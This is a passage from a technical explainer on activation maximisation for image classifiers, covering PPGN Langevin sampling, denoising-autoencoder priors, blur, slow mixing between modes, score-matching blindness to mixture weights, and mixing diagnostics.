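This value measures how far the target channel's activation exceeds those of the other channels. It lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't the probability of anything the network learned to predict. If the other 255 channels are at zero, a value of 0.97 requires an activation of about 9; if they are all at 50, it requires about 59. If one other channel matches the target, the value cannot exceed 0.5, however strongly the target responds. This favours images that show what is unique about a neuron, but it can also rule out natural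 ones. For example, a face detector and an eye detector should both respond to a portrait, and each response would lower the other's softmax value.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid comparing units altogether. They sample from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β a(x))

where a(x) is the activation and β sets the strength of its influence. Of all densities that reach a given average activation, this one departs least from p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) under q. If p is a standard Gaussian over one pixel and the activation is the pixel value itself, the formula moves the mean from 0 to β and leaves the spread unchanged.

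In this scheme the neuron contributes β∇a(x), the raw gradient that the PPGN framework rules out for classes. The raw activation is right here because the target is a distribution of images shifted towards a stronger response, whereas the log-softmax is right for drawing images given a class.

Zhou and colleagues also argue against a hard threshold on the activation, because the images that pass tend to be only slightly above it. In the one-pixel example, keeping only values above 3 gives an average of 3.28. The same concern applies to the 0.97 filter, although that filter only sorts samples the chain has already drawn.

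### What the altered rule samples

Free multipliers change the target density, and for small steps the change has a simple formula. Suppose a chain has drift η∇log p(x) and noise variance s². A correct Langevin sampler for some density q with the same noise has drift (s²/2)∇log q(x). The two chains are identical if

∇log q(x) = (2η/s²) ∇log p(x)

which means that q is proportional to p raised to the power 2η/s². Applied to both parts of the PPGN rule, this gives

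q(x) ∝ p(x)^(2ε₁/ε₃²) · p(y|x)^(2ε₂/ε₃²)

The chain targets p(x|y) only if ε₁ and ε₂ both equal ε₃²/2. If both are larger by the same factor, the chain targets p(x|y) raised to the power of that factor, which exaggerates differences in density. With an exponent of 10, an image with twice the density of another ends up with about a thousand times its density. Nguyen and colleagues describe this effect as a change of temperature, by analogy with physics, where a cold system stays near its lowest energy.

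Unequal multipliers change the weight of the classifier relative to the prior, which no single temperature can do. In the earlier example, the fooling image has a class probability of 0.9999 and the photograph has 0.6, but the prior density is a thousand times higher at the photograph. If ε₂ is more than about 13.5 times ε₁, the fooling image becomes more probable than the photograph again. (Here ε₁ multiplies the score itself, before it absorbs σ².) A good prior therefore protects against fooling images only as long as the neuron's multiplier isn't too large relative to the prior's.

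With a DAE, the exponent of the prior also depends on the training noise level, σ. The DAE's correction, R(x) − x, is σ² times the score of the blurred density p_σ, so the exponent is 2ε₁σ²/ε₃². If the chain adds noise at the training level, so that ε₃ = σ, the exponent is 2ε₁. The correct choice is then ε₁ = ½, which applies half of the correction. Applying all of it, with ε₁ = 1, would square the density. Hyvärinen arrives at the same factor of ½ and calls the method half-denoising.

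The one-pixel Gaussian from the previous section can be used to check this. The clean data have variance 4, σ is 1, and the DAE returns 0.8x, so the blurred density has variance 5 and its normalised square has variance 2.5. Without a neuron, the chain with the half step settles at a variance of 5.26, near the predicted 5, and the chain with the full step settles at 2.78, near the predicted 2.5. The differences arise because the steps are fairly large. Hyvärinen also shows how to get back from the blurred density to the clean one, using a chain that adds the noise first, then takes the half step and records the resulting image. The recorded values have variance 4.26, close to the 4 of the clean data.

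Many samplers depart from the correct balance, sometimes by accident. *Learning the Stein Discrepancy for Training and Evaluating Energy-Based Models without Sampling* (2020) deliberately scales up the gradient relative to the noise, because the correct chain can be slow to produce samples. *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) reports an apparent transcription error in the Langevin step of an earlier method, and suggests that the resulting lack of noise may have made the method behave more like gradient descent. Diffusion models with classifier guidance use the same sum of two gradients as PPGNs, as *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) explains. *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an adjustable weight on the classifier's gradient. This weight has the same role as the ratio of ε₂ to ε₁.

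### Why sample instead of taking the best image?

If ε₃ is zero, the exponents become infinite and the chain climbs to a peak. In high dimensions, the most probable image can be very unlike anything sampled from the density, so reaching the peak isn't necessarily an advantage.

One example is the standard Gaussian in 154,587 dimensions, whose mode is at the origin. A random sample's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 154,587 squared values that average 1 each, so its distance is about √154,587 ≈ 393. Nearly all samples lie between 391 and 395. Zhou and colleagues prove that for a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the probability of a sample within half the typical distance of the origin is at most e^(−9d/64), which is about e^(−21,700) for d = 154,587.

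The density at the origin is nevertheless e^(77,000) times higher than at a typical sample, give or take a few hundred in the exponent. Samples don't fall near the origin because there is so little volume there. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows in proportion to r^(d−1), and this growth outweighs the fall in density until r reaches about 393.

If the origin is the average training image, as in L2 decay, it is a featureless smear, while the samples look like coloured static. Photographs don't follow a Gaussian, but something similar probably happens with texture. The blades of grass in a lawn can be arranged in countless ways, each with a very low density. A flat green area may have a higher density than any one of these arrangements, although together they are far more probable. A search for the maximum would then favour the flat area.

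Maximising an activation minus a penalty has the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues show that the result is the mode of a density proportional to exp(a(x) − R(x)), where R is again the penalty. Adding a little noise to this mode doesn't make it representative, because in the Gaussian case the noise would have to move the image a distance comparable to 393. The mode also depends on how the image is encoded. Storing the logarithm of each brightness instead of the brightness can move the mode to a different picture, even though the probability of any given set of pictures stays the same.

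Samples can also reveal that a neuron responds to several kinds of image. A maximum shows only the input that excites the neuron most under a given penalty, though that may be enough for some purposes. A PPGN chain with a large exponent falls between sampling and maximising. Raising the standard Gaussian to the power k shrinks the typical distance from the mode by a factor of √k. This distance falls from 393 to 278 with k = 2, as in a full denoising step, and to 39 with k = 100.

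## Why did a denoising autoencoder on pixels model images poorly?

The most direct way to build a PPGN is to train a DAE on images and run the sampling chain on the pixels. This version, which Nguyen and colleagues call PPGN-x, was the first they tested. The images became blurrier as the chain ran and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. Some of the blur arises because a DAE outputs an average of possible clean images. It is harder to say how much of the blur came from this averaging and how much from the small network they used.

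### The PPGN-x experiment

The DAE encoded the image with one convolutional layer, modelled on the first layer of AlexNet, and turned the result back into an image with three upconvolutional layers, which enlarge a grid of features step by step. Training on unlabelled ImageNet photographs ran for 25,000 updates of 64 images each. The DAE therefore saw 1.6 million noisy images, or about one and a quarter passes through the collection.

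Nguyen and colleagues tried several noise levels and found that σ = 25.6 worked best. They describe this as 20% of the range of pixel values. On the usual scale from 0 to 255 it is 10%, so they may have taken the range to be 128.

For sampling they set (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) to (1, 10⁵, 25.6). With ε₁ = 1 the old image cancels out of the update rule, which becomes

xₜ₊₁ = R(xₜ) + 10⁵ ∇log p(y|xₜ) + N(0, 25.6²)

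Each step therefore replaces the image with its reconstruction, moves it towards the chosen class, and adds fresh noise of the same strength as in training. Nguyen and colleagues chose the classifier's multiplier by hand to get the best samples.

Under the previous section's exponent formula, these settings raise the prior to the power 2 and the classifier's probability to the power 305. The formula assumes small steps, so it is only a rough guide for PPGN-x. Relative to the prior, the classifier has about 153 times its correct weight. In the earlier comparison between a photograph and a fooling image, the photograph would now need a prior density about 10³⁴ times higher to be the more probable of the two. A good prior could easily supply this ratio, because it amounts to a factor of only 1.0005 for each of the 154,587 pixel values.

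The published examples show chains for two classes, "planetarium" and "kite" (the bird), some starting from a real photograph and others from random images. Nguyen and colleagues judged them by eye and drew the same conclusions from both starting points.

### How averaging produces blur

Take again the pixel whose clean value is −1 or 1 with equal probability. For a noisy input x, the weights of the two candidates are proportional to e^(−(x+1)²/2σ²) and e^(−(x−1)²/2σ²), and the weighted average simplifies to

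R(x) = tanh(x/σ²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Now suppose a program feeds each output back in as the next input. With σ = 1.2, a value of 0.9 becomes 0.55, then 0.37, 0.25 and 0.17, and it continues towards 0, which is mid-grey. With σ = 0.5, even a greyish value of 0.2 becomes 0.66 and then 0.99.

Below σ = 1, the blurred density has one peak for each clean value. Above it, the two peaks have merged into a single peak at 0, so following the score leads to a value that no clean image has. The peaks move inwards before they merge, and at σ = 0.9 they are at about −0.70 and 0.70.

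In a photograph the result is blur instead of uniform grey, because the candidates are alike across most of the picture. A row of five pixels might be dark at the left end and light at the right, with a sharp edge somewhere in between. If the noise leaves all four positions of the edge equally likely, the average replaces the edge with a ramp of equal steps from dark to light.

How much detail a noise level removes depends on how far apart the candidate images are. Two equally likely images merge into one peak once σ exceeds half the Euclidean distance between them, taken over all pixel values. At σ = 25.6, they merge if they are less than about 51 apart. A faint speck that changes the three colour values of one pixel by 20 each moves the image by only 35, so a DAE averages it away. Shifting an edge sideways by one pixel moves the image much further. If the edge is 100 pixels long and the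 values on either side differ by 50, the shift changes 300 values and moves the image by 866, so the DAE does not average it away.

An ideal DAE could therefore place such an edge almost exactly despite the noise. It would lose faint texture, but long, strong edges should stay sharp. A four-layer network has more difficulty because each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input. The filters in AlexNet's first layer, for example, cover 11 by 11 pixels, and combining the evidence along a long edge requires a much larger patch.

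Repeated denoising adds to the loss of detail. In the earlier example with two Gaussian pixels, the DAE keeps 80% of their shared brightness but only about 1% of their contrast. In a chain that uses the PPGN-x settings without a classifier, each step applies the full correction and then adds noise at the training level. If the DAE keeps a fraction k of a component, that component's long-run variance in the reconstructions is k/(1 + k) of its variance in the data. This is 44% for the brightness but only 1% for the contrast.

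The fine detail disappears in this example because the noise is much stronger than the contrast. A better network would not help, since the DAE here is already the best possible one. The full step is not the main cause either, because applying half of the correction, which is the right amount in theory, raises the brightness figure to 84% but the contrast figure only to 1.3%. Photographs are not Gaussian, however, and a good network can use their edges and repeated patterns to recover detail that would be lost here.

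### Too little noise and too much

A lower noise level would preserve more detail, but it would also restrict training to a smaller region around the data. For the pixel with clean values −1 and 1, noise of σ = 0.5 puts about 16% of the training inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. With σ = 0.1, only about three in ten million fall in that range, so training has hardly any influence on the network's output there.

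This can create false modes. If the network happened to return 0.3 for every input near 0.3, the arrows on both sides would point to 0.3. A chain that got there would tend to stay, as it would near a real mode.

Alain and Bengio found this kind of failure with points along a spiral. When they trained a DAE with too little noise, the arrows from each point to its reconstruction were short near the spiral but erratic further away. They sketch how a sampling chain could start on the spiral, leave it and end at a false mode, a fixed point where there are no data. In some cases this does little harm, but in others the samples become unusable. Training with enough strongly corrupted examples usually removed the problem. They say false modes can also arise when the network has too little capacity or training ends in a poor solution.

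But too much noise blurs the density and removes the details of interest. In a successful test, Alain and Bengio used a DAE to sample data along a curve in ten dimensions, with values between about −1.5 and 1.5. After trying several settings, they used a noise level of 0.1 both for training the DAE and for the chain's proposals. Even then, the samples seemed to come from the data with noise of that size added. Reducing both noise levels to 0.01 could keep the chain away from false modes, but the chain would then explore the data very slowly.

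The gaps in training are harder to avoid with images. In 154,587 dimensions, Gaussian noise of strength σ moves nearly every clean image a distance very close to 393σ, which is about 10,000 for σ = 25.6. An image of random pixels, spread evenly from 0 to 255, is about 29,000 away from uniform mid-grey, so a chain that starts from random pixels begins well outside the region that the noise reaches. The training data also includes almost no images with very little noise, which is why Bigdeli and Zwicker had to add fresh noise to an image before passing it to their DAE.

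PPGN-x adds such noise at every step, but after the first step it adds the noise to a reconstruction rather than a photograph. The DAE was trained to recover sharp photographs from noisy ones, not to restore detail that earlier reconstructions removed. This may be one reason the images got blurrier as the chain ran.

### Training on the chain's own output

Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy called walkback, which trains the DAE on images that its own sampling chain produces. Their DAE outputs a probability distribution over clean images, and the chain draws from this distribution, whereas PPGN-x uses the mean. For each clean training image u, the procedure is as follows:

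1. Add noise to u and store the noisy image, with u as its target.
2. Stop with probability ½.
3. Otherwise, draw a reconstruction of the noisy image from the current network.
4. Add noise to this reconstruction, store the result with the original u as its target, and go back to step 2.

The network then trains on all the stored pairs. If its chain tends to drift towards a false mode, the procedure collects inputs along the way, including ones that ordinary noise might almost never produce. Training on these inputs teaches the network to move them back towards the data. More noise or longer training also reduced the number of false modes, but Bengio and colleagues report that walkback helped even more.

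They tested walkback on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, using a network with 2,000 hidden units. The noise selected half of the pixels at random and set each to black or white with equal probability. Walkback always ran for five steps, which gave five noisy copies of each training image. With walkback, the network's samples contained fewer shapes that didn't look like digits, and a lower bound on the log probability of unseen digits rose from −142 to −116.

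This bound is an unreliable measure of image quality. Bengio and colleagues also computed it for a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older type of generative network, and got −233. Blurring that network's samples raised the figure to −112, better than the result with walkback. Blur did not help the DAE's samples, so the gain from walkback was probably real. But a measure that blur can raise so much would be poorly suited to studying PPGN-x. The images were also far simpler than photographs.

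Walkback has a further disadvantage for activation maximisation. A PPGN uses the DAE's arrow as a score, and the identity behind this requires each input to be a clean image plus Gaussian noise. The later steps of walkback produce inputs that don't meet this requirement. Bengio and colleagues argue that their own chain still recovers the data distribution, because their theory allows many other kinds of corruption, but this doesn't make the arrow of a walkback-trained DAE an exact score.

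Sampling a reconstruction, as Bengio and colleagues' chain does, would prevent the averaging that causes blur. For the pixel with σ = 1.2, an input of 0.9 would give 1 with probability 78% and −1 with probability 22%, but never grey. For a photograph, the network would have to model how all the pixels vary together. If it sampled each pixel independently, it could combine parts of different candidates, such as the left half of an edge in one position and the right half in another. Bengio and colleagues point out that a simple distribution is enough when the noise is small, because the remaining candidates are then close together. With more noise, the network may need to represent several separate possibilities. Avoiding blur this way therefore requires a more powerful network or less noise, and less noise brings back the false modes.

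### The relative weight of separate modes

A DAE can also learn the shape of each mode correctly but get the modes' relative weights wrong. In a prior for bell peppers, for example, close-ups of a single pepper and heaps on a market stall might both look right but appear in the wrong proportions. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes score matching as "completely blind" to the relative mass of two components with a gap between them. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020) examine the problem in more detail in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*.

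They consider a density made of two Gaussians,

p(x) = π₁ p₁(x) + π₂ p₂(x)

with weights π₁ and π₂ that add up to one. Near the centre of the first Gaussian, the second contributes almost nothing, so log p(x) is close to log π₁ + log p₁(x). The weight is a constant here and drops out of the gradient. The same happens near the other centre. Only in the gap between the two does the score depend noticeably on the weights.

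Suppose the Gaussians have a standard deviation of 1 and are centred at −6 and 6. The score at 0 is 0 if their weights are equal, and 1.2 if the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. However, the density at 0 is more than 30 million times lower than at the peaks. A training set would contain practically no examples there, so the loss would hardly change if the network got the score wrong.

Wenliang and Kanagawa measured the effect with the Fisher divergence, which is half the mean squared difference between two scores. In their example, changing the weights from equal to 0.4 and 0.6 gave a divergence of only 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. With weights of 0.001 and 0.999, it was still below 10⁻⁶. They note that a model with this fault may still work well for denoising, which only needs the local shape of the density. The wrong weights could matter when sampling over the whole space.

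Noise can help by widening the modes until they overlap, which puts training examples in the gap between them. But σ = 25.6 is probably far too little noise to do this for different kinds of photograph. If two unrelated photographs differ by about 60 in a typical pixel value, they are about 23,600 apart, and the halfway point is 460 standard deviations of the noise from either one, compared with 6 in the Gaussian example. A path of other plausible photographs between them would give the DAE some information about their relative weights, but for many pairs such a path may not exist. Noise at this level can therefore erase faint texture and still be much too weak to connect the main modes.

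Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, find that the score becomes informative about the weights at intermediate noise levels, where the modes overlap. They trained diffusion models, which use many noise levels, on compressed representations of handwritten ones and eights, with ones making up 40% of the data. The share of ones in the generated samples had a relative error within 1%. When they changed the sequence of noise levels to make the training loss less sensitive to the weights, the error rose to 31%, although the individual digits looked about as good as before. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) warns, however, that insensitivity to the weights may persist overall, because the loss also includes noise levels at which the modes are still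 separate.

Inspecting single images would not reveal an error of this kind. The error would matter for a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture, because the proportion of each kind in the samples would be a poor guide to how common it is among the photographs that excite the neuron.

### A flawed principle or a small network?

The PPGN-x experiment doesn't show how much of the blur was unavoidable at this noise level. The Gaussian example shows that even a perfect DAE can lose fine detail, and Nguyen and colleagues had already picked the best noise level they could find. But their network was small and trained only briefly. The DAE they later trained on feature codes got 100,000 updates, four times as many, and the generator they used with it got a million.

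Bigdeli and Zwicker's results suggest that a larger network would have done better. Their 20-layer DAE, trained at almost the same noise level, was a successful prior for restoring photographs. But a damaged photograph guided the restoration, whereas only a class label guides a PPGN-x chain.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried a stronger autoencoder on pixels, which they call Joint PPGN-x. It encodes the image into high-level features with a deep classifier, then turns these back into an image with a separately trained generator. They report that it worked better than PPGN-x but worse than a similar model that runs its chain on the features, though they do not show the samples. The improvement can't be attributed to capacity alone, because the training also changed. They trained the joint models with pixel noise of only σ = 1 and added an adversarial loss, which rewards images that a second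 network cannot distinguish from real ones. This loss favours sharp images over averages, so the output is no longer simply the mean of the possible clean images.

The evaluation leaves further doubt because Nguyen and colleagues give numerical scores for image quality and diversity only for their final model, so readers cannot tell how far PPGN-x fell short. They also set the classifier's multiplier by hand, so the published chains reflect that choice as well as the quality of the prior. A more informative test would train DAEs of increasing size at the same noise level, run each without a classifier, and measure how much fine detail remains after a few hundred steps. If the larger networks still lost most of the detail, the single noise level would be the more likely cause.

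## Why does the sampling chain mix slowly?

A chain mixes well if its samples soon stop depending on the starting image and it visits each mode in proportion to that mode's probability. PPGN-x changed its image only slightly over hundreds of steps. One likely reason is that its steps were short compared with the distance between different images. Regions of very low density also separate these images, and a strong neuron term can lower the density there further.

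### What a slow chain hides

One channel in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet is known as a face detector. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled images for it with a later PPGN, they got human faces, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets. A chain that began among the human faces and stayed there would have missed the houses, and running it longer would only have seemed to confirm that the channel detects human faces.

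Even a chain that does move can produce long runs of near copies. Suppose some property of the image, such as its brightness, has a correlation of ρ between successive steps, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further step. Then n images say as much about the average brightness as

n (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent images would. This number is the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.99, 2,000 images are worth only about 10.

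In one test of diversity, Nguyen and colleagues kept only the last image from each chain of 200 steps, because successive images are often correlated. Separate chains give more variety, but if each one stays in the first mode it reaches, the proportions of the different kinds of image depend on the starting points. The chains may also all reach the same mode, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as common in activation maximisation.

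### Small steps

Random noise has no preferred direction, so successive steps partly cancel. After n steps with noise of standard deviation s, the chain has typically moved a distance of s√n along any line, so going ten times as far takes a hundred times as many steps.

In PPGN-x, the noise at each step moves the whole image by about 10,000, but by only about 25.6 in any given direction, such as towards another photograph. If that photograph is about 23,600 away, as in the earlier estimate for unrelated photographs, noise alone would take around 850,000 steps to cover the distance. In 400 steps it would cover about 2%. This is only a rough guide, because the chain could reach many other photographs, but it suggests that a few hundred steps would have been too few even if nothing blocked the chain.

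The narrowest direction of the density limits how large the steps can be. In the earlier example with two pixels, the shared brightness has a variance of 4 and the contrast a variance of 0.01. Langevin sampling becomes unstable if s² exceeds four times the smallest variance, so s must stay below 0.2. With s = 0.1, the drift shrinks the brightness by only 0.125% per step, so its correlation with the starting value takes about 800 steps to fall to 37%. This density has a single mode, so the delay comes entirely from the step size.

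A DAE trained with more noise allows larger steps, because blurring widens the narrow directions. In their work on walkback, Bengio and colleagues recommend larger noise for faster mixing. With σ = 1 and half of the DAE's correction at each step, the brightness correlation falls to 37% in about 10 steps, but the larger noise also gives the samples more than 100 times the correct contrast variance.

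### Improbable regions between modes

In the earlier example of two equal Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −6 and 6, each Gaussian contributes e^(−18) of its peak height at the midpoint. The density there is therefore 2e^(−18) times its value at a peak, or about 3 in 100 million. If a Langevin chain starts at −6 and reaches −3, the drift pushes it back towards −6. It can cross to the other peak only through an unlikely run of noise in the opposite direction.

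For small steps, the average number of steps from −6 until the chain first reaches 6 is

(1/s²) ∫ dx/p(x)

with the integral running from −6 to 6. The places with the lowest density contribute most. With s = 0.1 the result is about 9 billion steps, although noise without any drift would typically cover the 12 units in 14,400.

Blurring the density with noise of σ = 3 raises the variance of each Gaussian from 1 to 10:

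| | Original density | Blurred with σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Density at the midpoint, relative to a peak | 0.00000003 | 0.33 |
| Average steps from −6 to 6, with s = 0.1 | 9 billion | 33,000 |
| Samples more than 3 units from both centres | 0.3% | 34% |

The noise helps the chain move between modes, but it also distorts the target distribution. A third of the samples now have values that the original density almost never produces. Diffusion models avoid this trade-off by starting with strong noise and gradually reducing it.

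The same conflict arises as a model of the data improves. Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012), in *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, explain that a poor model spreads probability into the regions between modes, so its samples look blurred and noisy but its chain moves easily between modes. As training concentrates the density around the data, mixing slows. A better DAE could therefore make a PPGN-x chain slower. PPGN-x produced blurry samples and still mixed slowly, because its noise could erase texture without connecting the main modes.

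### How a strong neuron term deepens a mode

According to the estimates in the previous sections, the PPGN-x settings raise the prior to the power 2 and the classifier's probability to the power 305. Squaring the density of the two Gaussians lowers the density midway between them from 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the peak to about 10⁻¹⁵.

The classifier's exponent can have a much larger effect. Suppose a classifier gives two kinds of pepper picture a probability of 0.9 and the pictures between them 0.5. In a correct sampler for p(x|y), this makes the pictures in between less probable by a factor of 1.8. An exponent of 305 raises that factor to roughly 10⁷⁸, so a class boundary that hardly matters in the correct density can become practically impassable.

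A large exponent can also nearly remove a mode from the results, even if the chain mixes perfectly. If one kind of picture has a class probability of 0.99 and another 0.98, raising these probabilities to the power of 305 makes the second kind about 22 times rarer relative to the first.

Nguyen and colleagues varied the multiplier of the learned prior in a PPGN that runs its chain on feature codes, while keeping the multiplier for the "planetarium" class neuron fixed. Without the prior, the chain did not mix at all. With a little, it moved from one planetarium to another, and with too much, it moved between generic images. This fits the idea that the neuron term traps the chain, although a larger prior multiplier also makes the chain's steps longer. Adding more noise to the same sampler often made the images worse and did not necessarily speed up mixing.

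### The same barriers make the score harder to learn

So far we have assumed that the score is exact. *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching* (Koehler, Heckett and Risteski, 2022) shows that the barriers that slow Langevin sampling also make it hard to learn a density from its score.

A barrier can be measured by cutting the space in two and dividing the probability of the smaller part by the total density along the cut. This ratio is large if the cut separates two probable regions through an improbable one. The largest ratio over all cuts is the isoperimetric constant. For a single standard Gaussian it is 1.25. For an equal mixture of two standard Gaussians centred at −6 and 6, a cut at 0 gives 0.5 divided by 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is about 82 million. After blurring with Gaussian noise of σ = 3, the same cut gives 24.

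A closely related number, the log-Sobolev constant C, appears in two inequalities. One concerns sampling. If a Langevin chain runs for a time t, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its current distribution and its target shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t/C). The other concerns learning. If p is the data density and q the learned one, then

KL(p, q) ≤ C · E ‖∇log p(x) − ∇log q(x)‖²

where KL(p, q) is the same kind of divergence, here between the data density and the learned one. With a small C, a model whose score is accurate must also be close to the data density. With a large C there is no such assurance.

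The two Gaussians show how weak this guarantee can be. A model with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of equal ones has a mean squared score error of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, but its divergence from the data is about 0.02, so C must be more than 8 million. The inequality therefore links the insensitivity to weights that Wenliang and Kanagawa described to the time a chain needs to cross between the Gaussians.

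For a density with peaks at −a and a, Koehler and colleagues also prove that some score-matching estimates have a higher variance than those from maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a density directly. The ratio of the variances grows at least as fast as e^(a²/8). The density midway between the peaks is e^(−a²/8) times its peak value, so the ratio grows at least as fast as this relative density shrinks.

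The proof requires a model that can change the weights of the two peaks separately from their shapes. In a simulation with 100,000 samples, score matching did much worse than maximum likelihood as the peaks moved apart. When the researchers removed the term that could shift probability from one peak to the other, the two methods performed about equally well. A neural network is flexible enough to have the problem. When they trained one with 2,048 hidden units for 300,000 steps on a mixture of two widely separated Gaussians, it learned their shapes almost perfectly but got their weights wrong.

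A PPGN whose prior has such barriers could therefore have two faults that are hard to tell apart. Its chain rarely leaves a mode, and even if it ran long enough to visit every mode, it might visit them in the wrong proportions. Running the chain longer would correct only the first fault.

### Mixing in deeper representations

Bengio and Mesnil's group proposed running the chain in a space where the barriers are lower. Their example is an image and its negative. In pixel space, nearly every pixel has to change at once to turn one into the other, and the intermediate images are improbable. If a network represents the image by abstract features and one of them records whether it is a negative, the chain only has to change that feature.

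They tested this with a contractive autoencoder and a deep belief network (a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines), using images of handwritten digits and 48 by 48 pixel faces from the Toronto Face Database. For each network, they ran a chain in the first or second layer, without a target neuron, and turned its states back into images.

Bengio and colleagues found that chains mixed faster in deeper layers. In their published sequences of 25 faces, the chain in the autoencoder's second layer moved quickly from women to men through various expressions, while the first-layer chain gave poor samples. On digits, the first-layer chain of a Boltzmann machine stayed on the same image, while the second-layer chain moved between classes. Deeper chains also visited more classes of face in 10, 20 or 100 samples, and the autoencoder mixed faster than the deep belief network.

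They measured the samples' quality by placing a small Gaussian around each of 10,000 generated images and computing the log-likelihood of unseen test images under the resulting density:

| Network | Images | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive autoencoder | Digits | 68 | 121 |
| Deep belief network | Digits | −244 | 138 |
| Contractive autoencoder | Faces | 592 | 2,110 |
| Deep belief network | Faces | 604 | 1,909 |

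In another experiment, the midpoint between two faces in pixel space could show two overlapping mouths, while the midpoint between their second-layer representations showed only one. Midpoints and noisy copies in the deeper layer also scored higher on the log-likelihood measure, which suggests that plausible images fill more of that space. The deeper features also improved classification, even though one might expect classes that lie closer together to be harder to tell apart. On digits, adding the second layer of the autoencoder lowered a linear classifier's error from 1.97% to 1.73%.

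The experiments support the claim that deeper chains mix better, but they don't isolate the cause. Adding the second layer changes the model of the data as well as the space in which the chain moves, and the log-likelihood measure improves with image quality as well as coverage. Counting the classes a chain visits tests mixing more directly, but a chain can visit every class and still produce only one kind of image in each. Nguyen and colleagues cite this work as a reason for moving their own chain from pixels to feature codes.

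### Langevin Dynamics Activation Maximization

Other researchers kept the chain in pixel space and changed its temperature. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, call their method Langevin Dynamics Activation Maximization (LDAM). With the two priors they use, its target distribution is

p(x) ∝ exp([a(x) − (λ₁/2)‖x‖² + λ₂ D(x)] / T)

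Here a(x) is the neuron's activation, the second term is L2 decay, and D(x) is the output of a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from the chain's samples. The temperature T divides the whole exponent, so a high value flattens the density. For the two Gaussians, T = 10 would raise the density at the midpoint from 3 in 100 million of the peak to about 18%.

LDAM lets a user change the settings while watching the chain. Raising the temperature or weakening the priors produces noisy, unnatural images, which settle into different natural-looking ones when the user restores the settings. A prior that makes single images more realistic can also make it harder for the chain to reach others. A strong discriminator caused what Jiang and colleagues call mode-locking, in which the chain samples only within one class, so they reduce the discriminator's weight during exploration.

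LDAM's code doesn't sample exactly from this formula. It rescales the gradients of some priors, adds momentum to the updates, and multiplies the gradient and the noise by the same step size β. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ before this multiplication, the exponent formula for the PPGN rule gives a temperature of βσ²/2, ignoring momentum and rescaling. Halving the step size to explore more finely would then also halve the temperature, making it harder to leave a mode.

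Jiang and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one whose weights were averaged over the last five rounds of training. The image for the digit 4 had one dark vertical stripe with the ordinary classifier and many with the averaged one. They concluded that the averaged network responds to a more diverse set of inputs. They saw a similar effect in a classifier of small colour photographs, particularly for birds, cats and dogs. Adding the discriminator made these objects easier to recognise but left fewer modes visible. They also ran LDAM on AlexNet and on ResNet, a deeper classifier, where a higher discriminator weight brought out more of the overall structure.

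Many of these pictures are averages of successive samples, so several stripes in one picture could come from several kinds of 4 or from single samples that each contain several stripes. Jiang and colleagues say that the chain will explore the whole distribution given enough time, but they give no bound on that time and no numerical measure of mixing. They treat a chain as ready once the activation has passed a threshold and become stable, which can happen while the chain is still in its first mode.

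### How to measure mixing

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a chain's values a given number of steps apart. If it falls to zero quickly, the effective sample size is large. However, both measures can mislead when a chain has never left its mode. In the two-Gaussian example with s = 0.1, a chain around −6 loses most of its autocorrelation within a few hundred steps, so its effective sample size looks adequate even though it has missed half of the distribution.

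Comparing chains with different starting points can reveal this. The Gelman–Rubin statistic sets the variation between chains against the variation within each. For long chains it is approximately

√(1 + variance of the chain means / average variance within a chain)

and should be close to 1. If one chain stays around −6 and another around 6, the means have a variance of 72 and the statistic is about 8.5. If both start at −6, it is close to 1 and the missing mode goes unnoticed, so the starting points have to be varied. For a neuron, they could be photographs of different kinds that all excite it strongly.

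*MCMC Should Mix* (2020) applied both tests to models of images. In pixel space, the autocorrelation remained high even with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that gives the moving point momentum. In a learned latent space, the autocorrelation vanished within 200 steps with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but took more than 1,000 with a Langevin chain. The Gelman–Rubin statistic was consistent with these results.

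Nguyen and colleagues judged mixing by looking at frames and videos from their chains. The PPGN-x frames look nearly the same, which is enough to show that the chain hardly moved. Visual inspection is less reliable for chains that do move, because a viewer can see that the pictures change but cannot tell whether the chain has missed a mode or visits the modes in the right proportions.

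## Does sampling in a network's feature space help?

Moving the search from pixels to a network's features made the images much more realistic, and in the best versions the sampling chain also moved between different images of the same class. Much of the realism comes from a generator, a network that turns a feature code into an image. There is weaker evidence that a denoising autoencoder on the codes helps. The version with the best images uses an autoencoder trained without noise, and the noise it adds while sampling is too small to have much effect.

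### A generator as the prior

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced Deep Generator Network Activation Maximization (DGN-AM), which searches for a feature code h instead of an image. A generator G turns the code into an image G(h), the classifier processes it, and the search changes the code until the target neuron responds strongly.

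The code consists of 4,096 activations from fc6, the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. Each neuron in this layer takes input from the whole picture, whereas a neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a patch.

The generator came from earlier work by Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox. During its training, a fixed encoder E, which is the classifier up to fc6, computes the code h = E(x) of a photograph x. The generator then has to rebuild the photograph from this code. Its loss has three parts:

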